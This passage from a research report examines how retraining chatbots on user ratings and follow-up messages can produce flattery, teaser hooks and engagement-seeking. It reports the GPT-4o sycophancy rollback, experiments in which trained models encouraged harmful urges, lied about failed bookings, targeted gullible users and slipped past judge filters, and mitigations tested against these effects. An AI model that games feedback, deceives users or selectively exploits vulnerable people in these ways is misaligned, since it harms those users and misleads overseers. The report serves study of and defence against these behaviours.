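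OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that on Tuesday Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and said he hoped it would be complete for paid users later that day.

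The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. It had problems too, since Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A company releases a whole model, so an unwanted behaviour can remain because the same model is better at something else.

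### The training reward and the choice of release

User signals could have made ChatGPT more sycophantic in two ways. The new reward could have taught the model to flatter users. The A/B test could also have led OpenAI to choose a more flattering candidate, even if training had not rewarded flattery.

OpenAI confirmed that it had added the reward, but the size of the reward's effect is unknown. Neither the company nor the Times said how heavily the ratings were weighted or compared otherwise identical models trained with and without them. GG's sycophancy suggests that the April reward was not the only cause, unless OpenAI had used something similar in March.

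Reporting by The Wall Street Journal makes it plausible that user preferences influenced GPT-4o before the April update. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that engineers had trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Schechner and colleagues also reported that engineers kept using these preferences for later updates because users liked GPT-4o, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

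Repeated training on users' preferences resembles the feedback loop more closely than a single added reward does. But this doesn't show that the loop caused the flattery, because GPT-4o could also have learned to flatter users from ratings of an unrelated model's replies.

OpenAI and the employees interviewed by the Times agree that user approval influenced the release. How much weight managers gave to return rates is less certain. Users preferred HH and were also more likely to return to it daily, so the decision does not show which result mattered more, and no one has published the size of either difference.

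It is also unclear how much the choice among candidates added to the flattery. If all of them were equally sycophantic, picking HH made no difference, although cancelling the release would have. Choosing among a few similar candidates would usually change a behaviour only slightly, but OpenAI's candidates came from different training recipes and may have varied widely.

OpenAI had just begun rewarding thumbs-up ratings in training, and its A/B tests also counted them as a sign of success. This overlap made the tests a weaker check on training, because a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings by flattery would also do well in the tests. The expert testers could notice the flattery because they judged the replies by a different standard.

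OpenAI had relied on users' preferences for earlier releases. In August 2024, it announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, but it could not yet describe in detail how the replies differed, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A company that selects models this way may not learn which habits it has selected until after release.

### Did the update make conversations longer?

There is much less evidence on whether HH prolonged conversations. OpenAI's two accounts discuss flattery and emotional validation but give no figures for messages per conversation or time spent. The most direct evidence is Model Behavior's complaint that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. The testers were experienced, but their judgement does not show how users responded.

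When it announced the update, OpenAI described the model as "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. That might have meant more suggestions and follow-up questions, some of them useful. OpenAI did not say how it had trained the model to be proactive, or whether that training caused the eagerness the testers noticed.

The figures on daily return are evidence about engagement, but they do not establish that flattery brought users back. The update also aimed to improve memory and problem-solving in science, which could have made ChatGPT more useful. Experiments have found that sycophancy raises people's stated willingness to use a chatbot again, so flattery may have contributed. To find out how much, OpenAI would have had to test a version with the same improvements and less flattery.

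The people in the A/B test had liked HH, but the company's most vocal users complained as soon as it was released to everyone. The complainers may have been a minority whose dislike barely affected the test's averages. Flattery that is pleasant in one reply may also become tiresome over a few days, in which case a longer test might have given a different result.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that a series of updates in early 2025 increased use of ChatGPT, but they do not say how much of the increase came from HH, which was available to everyone for only a few days. They also describe nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of whom used it for hours every day. These cases show why long, validating conversations can be dangerous, but we cannot tell from them how often the updates caused the crises, because people in crisis may use a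 chatbot more whatever its style.

OpenAI's own research has the same limitation. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This was a correlation, and the study predates HH.

### New tests and continued pressure for growth

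After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes mainly affect which models are released.

OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback in training "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this would help depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Asking people a month later whether ChatGPT's advice had worked could expose harmful flattery, while counting how many people were still using ChatGPT might reward that flattery.

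OpenAI's later releases offer some evidence that it followed through. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some users found it cold, so OpenAI made it warmer and had it use phrases such as "good question" more often. OpenAI said its internal tests had found no increase in flattery, The Decoder reported. So the company was checking for the problem it had missed in April, although a test for flattery would not necessarily detect hooks.

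The pressure to increase use continued in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. This was a business target, not a training reward, but it could influence which signals engineers use and which models the company releases.

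Altman declared a "code red" at the start of December, as Google's competing models improved. In a memo, he called for improvements to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Schechner and colleagues reported that the memo also referred to the kind of user signals that had helped make GPT-4o popular. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, a short summary of press coverage, adds that OpenAI planned to rely more on such signals. This reporting doesn't establish how OpenAI changed its training as a result, or how much weight it gave to other rewards.

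### Teaser endings and the Model Spec

A more direct sign of engagement-seeking appeared in 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". These phrases closely resemble the invented line about a sentence that makes landlords pay up. OpenAI also listed "If you want…", which can introduce a useful offer.

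The announcement confirms that a mainstream assistant had this habit and that its developer considered it a fault. OpenAI did not say how common the teasers were, how far the update reduced them or where they came from. Two weeks earlier, it had released a version of GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer "dead ends" and other interruptions to the flow of conversation, which it said directly reflected user feedback. Training a model to avoid dead ends could plausibly make it more likely to end replies with a hook. But the timing alone is weak evidence that this happened, and the teasers may predate that version.

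OpenAI's written policy now opposes engagement for its own sake. In September 2025 the company added a section called "No other objectives" to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as a commitment to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A section added in October 2025 discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

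The word "non-beneficial" allows longer conversations that help people, so the commitment depends on how OpenAI measures benefit. In 2025 a company spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI tracks whether users return, since returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But users may also return because ChatGPT flatters them.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency. OpenAI defines supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, leaving more to the model's judgement.

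Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. In one passage he quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not anticipate, and asks the model to consider how a user might respond after thinking more carefully, without deciding for them. This describes the April 2025 failure well, but OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released HH.

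A policy therefore needs tests of whether models follow it. OpenAI has published such tests for the text-based parts of the Spec, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That average combines many kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well and still end too many replies with a teaser.

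## Experiments that train language models on user feedback

OpenAI has not published a comparison of GPT-4o trained with and without users' ratings. Researchers can run a similar process on smaller models and control what the users reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

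### Several rounds of simulated ratings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from replies labelled good or bad without needing pairs. Training continued until ratings stopped rising.

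The four settings covered 28 types of situation and about 128,000 opening prompts. In each setting, a harmful reply could earn a good rating.

| Setting | Why harmful replies earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user describes an urge to gamble, drink or steal | The user wants encouragement | To encourage the urge and omit its costs |
| Booking assistance: the booking tool fails | The user cannot see the error and dislikes hearing about it | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
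| Action advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful | Users who try it have a good experience and rate later replies higher | To omit the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead |
| Political questions: a user's question reveals their views | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was considering selling medication from work. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid detection.

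In the booking results, the model sometimes responded to a failed booking by asking the user for more information instead of reporting the error. This is close to engagement-seeking, because the question adds a turn without helping the user. Cursor's Composer similarly asked questions to put off risky edits.

### Targeting a small minority

Williams and colleagues first used simulated users who all rewarded harmful replies. In the therapy-talk experiments, they then mixed these exploitable users with others who rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, and the exploitable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of users.

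Keeping only the highest-rated conversations can give a small group of users great influence. Suppose a developer ranks 1,600 conversations together and keeps the top 100 as positive examples. If exploitable users account for 32 of the 1,600 and give the highest ratings, their share rises from 2% of all conversations to 32% of the positive examples.

The model learned to distinguish exploitable users from others even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In one follow-up, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was a favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. In the second, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of those conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

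Months of saved history give a chatbot many more clues about a user than a favourite colour does. If it learned to use hooks only with the people who respond to them, average conversation length might hardly change. For example, if the conversations of 2% of users doubled from 5 turns to 10, the average would rise only from 5 to 5.1.

### Safety data and a judge model

In one of two attempts to prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples from two public datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data. A likely reason is that the model could learn to follow the safety examples in most contexts while still encouraging users in the contexts where encouragement had earned high ratings.

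In some experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged conversations and removed harmful ones before training. One version used a general instruction and another used a list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. A fourth used the flagged conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

Filtering backfired in booking assistance. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge often failed to detect this, although it had access to the tool's errors and was explicitly instructed that hiding them was deceptive.

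In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce harmful replies consistently. The remaining conversations were borderline, and training on the highest-rated of them seems to have been enough to teach the behavior. A filter that removes needy pleas but lets curiosity hooks through could fail in the same way, since the hooks would still get replies.

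### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes a quiz answer when the user suggests a different one, and whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. The toxicity test counts offensive completions of unfinished sentences.

Training on exploitable feedback often left these scores unchanged. A model trained with only 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved some models' scores without making them behave much better in therapy conversations, so a developer relying on the scores would have thought the mitigation had worked.

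The learned behaviour also appeared outside the situations used in training. For example, a model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. The tests missed this behaviour mainly because they covered other things. To find targeted behaviour, a developer has to test the model on conversations like those it was trained on, including some with the few users it might treat differently.

Reading the model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, which they call motivated reasoning. They needed an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations, and such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its reply.

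### How much the simulation can establish

This is an early result on a small model. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to Llama. All of these models date from 2024, and current chatbots might learn the same behaviour more or less readily. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies a related problem, misalignment in models that compete for audiences.

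A more serious objection is that Williams and colleagues built the exploitable feedback into the simulation. The booking tool consistently failed, and the simulated users enjoyed the harmful things they tried. They accept that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. Simulated users can also differ from real ones in important ways. In PRISM-X, one pattern of flattery between users and chatbots ran in opposite directions for simulated and real users.

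The result for 2% of users partly answers this objection, because the feedback need only be realistic for a small minority. Such a minority is plausible because, in Anthropic's data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude might distort their beliefs or actions. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

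The experiment provides much weaker evidence on conversation length. Conversations had one turn in the therapy-talk and political-question settings and at most two in the others, where simulated users could leave early. This left the model little opportunity to lengthen a conversation.

How the researchers scored a conversation would also matter in a longer test. The paper describes the score in one place as the sum of the ratings for each turn and in another as their average. Two replies rated 6 beat a single reply rated 9 if the ratings are added, but lose if they are averaged. Because every rating is positive, adding them rewards extra turns, even if the developer intended to reward only satisfaction.

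Trials with up to ten steps were unstable and produced no more harm than the short conversations. The training method may be the reason, since *UserRL* (2025) later trained models on multi-turn conversations with simulated users and reported that the models became more effective and efficient.

The researchers showed that repeated training on exploitable ratings teaches harmful behaviour. But they didn't compare this with training only on ratings of conversations with the original model, which might have taught some of the same behaviour.

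### Learning from the user's next message

Most users never rate a reply, so several recent methods infer feedback from the user's next message. Four of them use data from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The four would probably treat a hook differently. Suppose the chatbot ends the tenant's letter with the teaser about a sentence that makes landlords pay up, and the tenant replies, "Yes, what is it?"

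*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort users' follow-ups into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It drops most of the neutral cases and trains a reward model on the other four categories, scored from 1 to 4. A relevant follow-up question counts as positive engagement and scores 3, so a teaser that prompts one would probably receive the second-highest score.

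Relevant follow-up questions are far more common than praise. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral and 1% expressed satisfaction. In a smaller manual check, 14% of the neutral messages were relevant follow-up questions, which comes to about 11% of all follow-up messages. A label that counts these questions as positive could therefore depend much more on whether users stay on topic than on whether they say they are pleased.

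Peng and colleagues also relabel neutral messages as positive if they closely resemble a positive message within two turns. This added about 12,000 positive examples, an increase of 29%. Long conversations on one topic contain more similar messages close together, so this relabelling may favour such conversations.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to look for nine signs of user satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. When a user seems dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarises what they wanted, a model writes a better reply, and training favours the new reply over the original. If a user answers a teaser with "Yes, what is it?", that might match none of the signs and have no effect. If GPT-4 read it as a complaint about insufficient detail, training would favour a new reply over the teaser. The signs of satisfaction include "personal details" and the signs of dissatisfaction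 include "no engagement", so the labels are not fully separate from engagement.

Wang and colleagues turn users' follow-ups into explicit rules, and might extract the rule "include the sentence that gets landlords to pay". Their method would then favor a letter containing the sentence over one that left it out. It also groups similar requests and checks whether the model could have predicted the users' rules without seeing their feedback. If so, the method trains an add-on to write better replies directly. Otherwise, it trains a critic that suggests revisions, because surprising feedback is more likely to be noise.

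The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which rescores each reply in light of the user's follow-up, might also discourage the teaser. Given the tenant's request for the sentence, the model may be more likely to provide it immediately and less likely to write the teaser. But the request could also make a teaser more likely, because it suggests that the reply contained one. Nobody has reported testing these methods on teasers, so these are only inferences from how the methods work.

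### What the methods improved and what they measured

The most common test of these methods is AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges competing replies to about 800 prompts. The version in the table corrects for such judges' bias toward long replies.

| Method | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% |
| Shi and colleagues (*WildFeedback*) | Phi 3 | AlpacaEval win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9% |
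| Peng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval win rate rose from 33.1% to 41.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | phi-4 | Score on tasks with long inputs and short outputs rose from 46.5 to 52.6, with simulated users |

User feedback does not explain all of these gains. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when the researchers trained it on pairs of replies that GPT-4 had written and ranked, without user feedback. Most of the improvement in *WildFeedback* may therefore have come from learning to write like GPT-4.

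Kleine Buening and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B directly on the logged replies, which lowered its win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%, whereas their own method raised it to 46.1%. This shows that their method did more than train the model to imitate the logged replies. Those replies came partly from older and weaker models, so the fall is weak evidence about what happens when a chatbot is trained on its own replies.

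Peng and colleagues used the same reward model to train two copies of Llama, one on replies sampled beforehand from the original model and the other on replies sampled from the latest version during training. The average score across six tests rose from 58.1 to 58.6 for the first copy and to 62.6 for the second. Part of the difference may be because the second copy was trained on replies chosen from eight per prompt instead of four. Still, sampling from the latest version seems to let training optimise for a reward much further. That improved test scores here, but if the reward favoured engagement hooks, it might also spread them faster.

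They also found that a few labels can have a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers corrected 572 labels that reflected such complaints, about 0.3% of a dataset of roughly 186,000. The smaller reward model preferred justified refusals 90% of the time with the correction and 29% without it. The researchers could make this correction only because they knew which error to look for.

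The main evaluations in the four papers don't measure conversation length, flattery or dependence on the chatbot. *WildReward* tests whether style and long replies mislead its reward model, but that test doesn't measure any of the three either. Wang and colleagues used that reward model to judge their results on real conversations, so a reply that invited another question could have raised their score.

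Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that training on users' follow-up messages could reward evasive or misleading replies, and that users could steer a continually updated model towards manipulation. In tests with simulated users, after just 50 interactions, the updated model's replies suited one user's preferred style better than the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences, the model soon reversed its behaviour. A chatbot could presumably unlearn a hook for keeping users talking as quickly, if users' replies made clear that they disliked it.

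### The missing experiment

The closest published test of repeated retraining on interactions with real people, *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), used a picture game. Paid workers typed instructions to help an 8-billion-parameter model pick the right 3 to 5 of ten abstract shapes. A language model then judged each move from the workers' follow-up messages, and the researchers retrained the game-playing model on the moves judged to have been well received.

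After six rounds, the best version's success rate had risen from 31% to 82%, and the average game had shortened from 8.9 to 6.7 turns. When the researchers redeployed the original model in the last round, it succeeded in only 33% of games, so the improvement did not come from workers learning to give better instructions.

In this case, retraining on users' follow-ups made conversations shorter. The workers had a clear goal, and the game ended when they reached it. The player could only select or deselect pictures, so it could not write a teaser. The result is evidence that retraining on user signals does not always lengthen conversations, but we cannot infer from it what a chatbot that can write any text would learn.

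Work from 2026 comes close in other ways to testing whether retraining on deployment conversations makes a chatbot seek engagement. Wang and colleagues trained a model on one batch of logs, collected a second batch with the updated model and trained again. Performance improved on most tasks, but the users were simulated and the researchers did not track length. Meta's retraining involved real users and many versions of the model, but it explicitly rewarded engagement.

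A direct test would compare three copies of a chatbot. In each round, one copy would be retrained on its own conversations and another on new conversations with the third copy, which would never change. Researchers would randomly assign each user to one copy for the whole study. Conversations with the unchanged copy would also show whether the users themselves had changed. The researchers would need to repeat the whole process several times because training runs can differ by chance.

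Experiments should also use more than one training signal. Plain fine-tuning with every turn weighted equally would test whether the model drifts toward the behaviour found in longer conversations, since those contribute more turns. Training on a label that counts related questions from the user as positive, as *WildReward* does, would test whether selection favours replies with hooks that keep the user talking.

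Hooks would be easy to measure, because the researchers could send every copy the same opening messages without involving users. They would need about 4,700 replies from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11.8% in the share of replies with hooks, the first step in the earlier filter example, at the usual 5% significance level.

Measuring conversation length requires real users. If length had a standard deviation of 4 turns, detecting a difference of a quarter of a turn would take about 4,000 conversations per copy, and detecting a tenth of a turn would take about 25,000. In the hypothetical case where 2% of users talk twice as long, the average changes by only a tenth of a turn, so the researchers would need to examine individual users as well as averages.

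The researchers would also need to find out whether the extra turns helped. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that in 83% of messages after the fifth turn in WildChat, users tried a request again and gave the chatbot feedback. Long conversations may therefore often mean that the chatbot keeps getting something wrong. A week later, the researchers could ask users, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, whether they had solved their problem.

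Chen and colleagues spent $11,180 on 7,230 games, or about $1.55 each. At that price, 4,000 conversations with each of three copies in each of six rounds would cost about $111,000, before any repeats. Paid workers may want to finish quickly, so volunteers who bring their own problems would make a better test. A company that already runs A/B tests could recruit them far more easily than a university.

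The outcome is hard to predict. Pang and colleagues found that their selected BlenderBot replies asked more questions. They suggested that redeploying the chatbot could correct any excess, because users would react badly to too many questions. In that case, hooks might increase for a round or two and then decline. If hooks instead kept the same advantage every round, as in the filter example, their share would rise from 10% to about 25% in six rounds, which the experiment could easily detect.

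## Which mitigations have been tested

No one has shown that a mitigation stops retraining on deployment conversations from making a chatbot seek engagement. Researchers have tested remedies for related problems, such as biased recommendation logs, flattery and reward hacking. Most of these tests used simulated users, and some didn't involve a chatbot. How well a remedy would work here depends on why retraining makes the chatbot seek engagement. The cause could be patterns the old model left in the logs, the choice of label, or users' own curiosity.

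### Correcting the logs

A recommender's logs contain many clicks and ratings for whatever the previous version displayed most. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, correct for this by giving more weight to ratings of items that the system was unlikely to show. In its basic form, the correction is

weight = 1 / probability that the system recommended this item to this user at that time.

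Suppose a chatbot ended 900 of 1,000 replies with a hook and 100 without one, and users gave a thumbs-up to 60% of each kind. The logs would then contain 540 thumbs-ups for replies with a hook and 60 for replies without. Dividing each count by the chatbot's probability of producing that kind of reply (0.9 or 0.1) gives 600 for both, which correctly shows that users like them equally.

Krauth and colleagues extend the method to items that a system cannot recommend again, for instance because the user has already seen them. The extension assumes that an item's effect on ratings stays the same over time, that recommending one item does not change the ratings of others, and that every item had some chance of reaching each user at some point.

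The correction has been tested only on simulated recommender users. In one test, 3,000 users each rated 20 items that a recommender had steered them towards, and a model then predicted their ratings of 20 items chosen at random. The average squared error was 2.00 with no correction, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 1.82 with the new one.

The correction made different users' recommendations less similar in a simulation based on real film ratings, but more similar in the simulated world that Chaney and colleagues had designed. In that world, a recommender trained on randomly chosen items also produced more similar recommendations than the uncorrected one did, so the feedback loop did not cause the similarity.

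Applying the correction to a chatbot would be difficult because any particular reply is extremely improbable. If a reply had 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, its weight would be about 10³⁰. A developer would have to weight broad styles instead, such as replies with and without a hook, and would need to know in advance which styles matter. The correction also doesn't change users' preferences. If 70% of users answer hooks and 60% answer plain endings, the correction will estimate both rates accurately, but a chatbot trained to get answers will still learn to use hooks.

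Another approach is to screen logged conversations for traits the next model would learn from them. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which came from research with Anthropic, introduced a way to do this. The researchers prompt a model to display a trait such as sycophancy, then prompt it to avoid the trait. They subtract the model's average internal activations when avoiding the trait from those when displaying it, which gives a direction called a persona vector. A training reply gets a high score if its activations lie further in that direction than those of the reply the model would have written itself.

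The researchers tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with various chatbots. Fine-tuning a small model on the highest-scoring replies made it show more of the trait than fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones. This remained true after another language model had removed replies that openly displayed the trait. The screen might therefore catch some of the borderline conversations that got past the judge filters of Williams and colleagues, although nobody has tested it there.

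The published tests used vectors for sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up, but not for teasers. A developer could try to build a teaser vector in the same way. The tests covered a single round of training on logs that other models had written.

The score compares each logged reply with what the model would write anyway, so when a chatbot trains on its own unfiltered logs, the average score is about zero, even if the chatbot already uses hooks constantly. The screen could show that a filter had favoured hooks, because the replies that passed would score higher than the rest. To find a habit that had built up over several releases, the developer would have to compare the logs with replies from an older model.

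### Changing the signal

When users rate advice immediately, their ratings partly reflect how well they expect things to turn out. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by making users more optimistic, whether or not the optimism is justified. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by collecting feedback after the evaluator has seen the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm, so a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result.

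In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shoppers had to ask about them. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

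When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that a product met the shopper's requirement when none did. When it trained on ratings given after shoppers learned whether their purchase was suitable, satisfaction and value both rose. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

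They then had 200 people use shopping assistants trained in these two ways, with each person assigned to one at random.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

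People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so an A/B test that compared only immediate ratings would not have shown the difference. This result is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, although the requirements and purchases were hypothetical and all the training feedback came from a language model.

The experiment did not measure whether hindsight feedback discourages needless turns. Participants chose from set questions in at most two rounds and read replies written in advance. An evaluator using hindsight could also miss the landlord teaser. If the tenant gets the deposit back, the outcome is good even though the chatbot took an extra turn to supply a sentence it could have put in the letter. The evaluator would have to see a shorter conversation with the same result to know that the turn was unnecessary.

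Developers can also combine a user signal with other rewards, as Meta did when it trained its assistant on heart reactions, helpfulness and safety. This is the only mitigation of this kind with a published test on a live chatbot. Lowering the weight on hearts reduced the needless goodbyes but did not eliminate them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* does not report results for a model trained on hearts alone, so readers cannot tell from this test how much the other two rewards helped.

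Meta's way of combining the rewards may have weakened their effect. It used a separate set of prompts for each reward, and it scored replies to prompts from real use only on the predicted chance of a heart. A goodbye in one of those replies could therefore raise that score with no helpfulness score to offset it. Scoring every reply on all three measures might have discouraged goodbyes more.

Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones. The researchers first tried to correct this known bias by removing such examples from the heart predictor's data, but this barely helped. They then relied on the safety reward to correct it, yet safety scores still fell by similar amounts at both weights on hearts.

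Adding a second judgement can make the problem worse if it also favours longer conversations. The scoring guide in *EthicMind* (2026), a framework for emotional conversations, reserves scores of 7 or more out of 10 for tailored replies that encourage reflection or further dialogue. It exempts farewells, which would protect users who are clearly trying to leave, but it could still give a lower score to a complete answer that needs no follow-up.

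*EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support with simulated users, treats conversations that end early as failures by the chatbot. This is reasonable if users leave because they feel unsupported, the main reason in the test. However, one model that the researchers examined closely became more repetitive as conversations went on. If a developer used this measure to counterbalance a continuation label, both would reward the chatbot for keeping people talking.

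### Limiting the incentive to influence users

A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement can benefit from changing what people like, for example by steering them towards interests that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to discourage this by scoring each choice a user makes in three ways:

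objective = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under "natural" preferences.

Natural preferences are those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A recommender that changes people's tastes can still score well on the first term, but it will score badly on the other two if its suggestions would not have appealed to them without that change.

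Carroll and colleagues tested this only on simulated recommender users. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences behaved more predictably, which created an incentive for the recommender to push everyone towards those preferences. The table shows the results of training with direct access to the simulated users.

| Training | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Total |
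|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, all three terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| One step at a time, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| One step at a time, all three terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

The total rose partly because the penalised recommenders trained on it. The more informative result is that the long-term recommender could keep users close to their initial and natural preferences while still engaging them. But this reduced engagement by about 30%, which would be a large loss for a company that depends on it.

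Because a real developer cannot observe preferences directly, Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories and used it to train new recommenders. The penalty still raised the true total from 3.36 to 15.52. The network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total as 7.17 but correctly ranked that recommender below the penalised one.

Random chatbot replies would be useless as a baseline for how users would change naturally. A developer might instead use a frozen older model, but that model's habits would then count as natural. The penalty might discourage a chatbot from teaching users that responding to hooks is rewarding. It would miss a teaser that exploits users' existing curiosity, because that works without changing their preferences. It could also penalise good changes, such as a tenant becoming interested in housing law and asking more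 questions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to sacrifice some reward now to set up a larger one later. Their method gives each action credit only for its own reward, r_I, plus an approval score, r_A, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be for what comes next. Training maximises

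r_I + r_A

for one step at a time. The overseer has to predict the action's consequences without observing them.

This could affect hooks. In a made-up example, a complete letter earns a reward of 8 and ends the conversation. A letter with a teaser earns 7, and supplying the missing sentence in the next turn earns another 6. Counting both turns favours the teaser, by 13 to 8, while counting only the first favours the complete letter, by 8 to 7.

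Training a model to maximize only its immediate score would also discourage useful questions. If asking for the tenant's country scores 2 and drafting the letter without asking scores 6, the model will not ask. An overseer who understands why the country matters could add 7 to the question's score, which brings it to 9 and makes asking the better choice.

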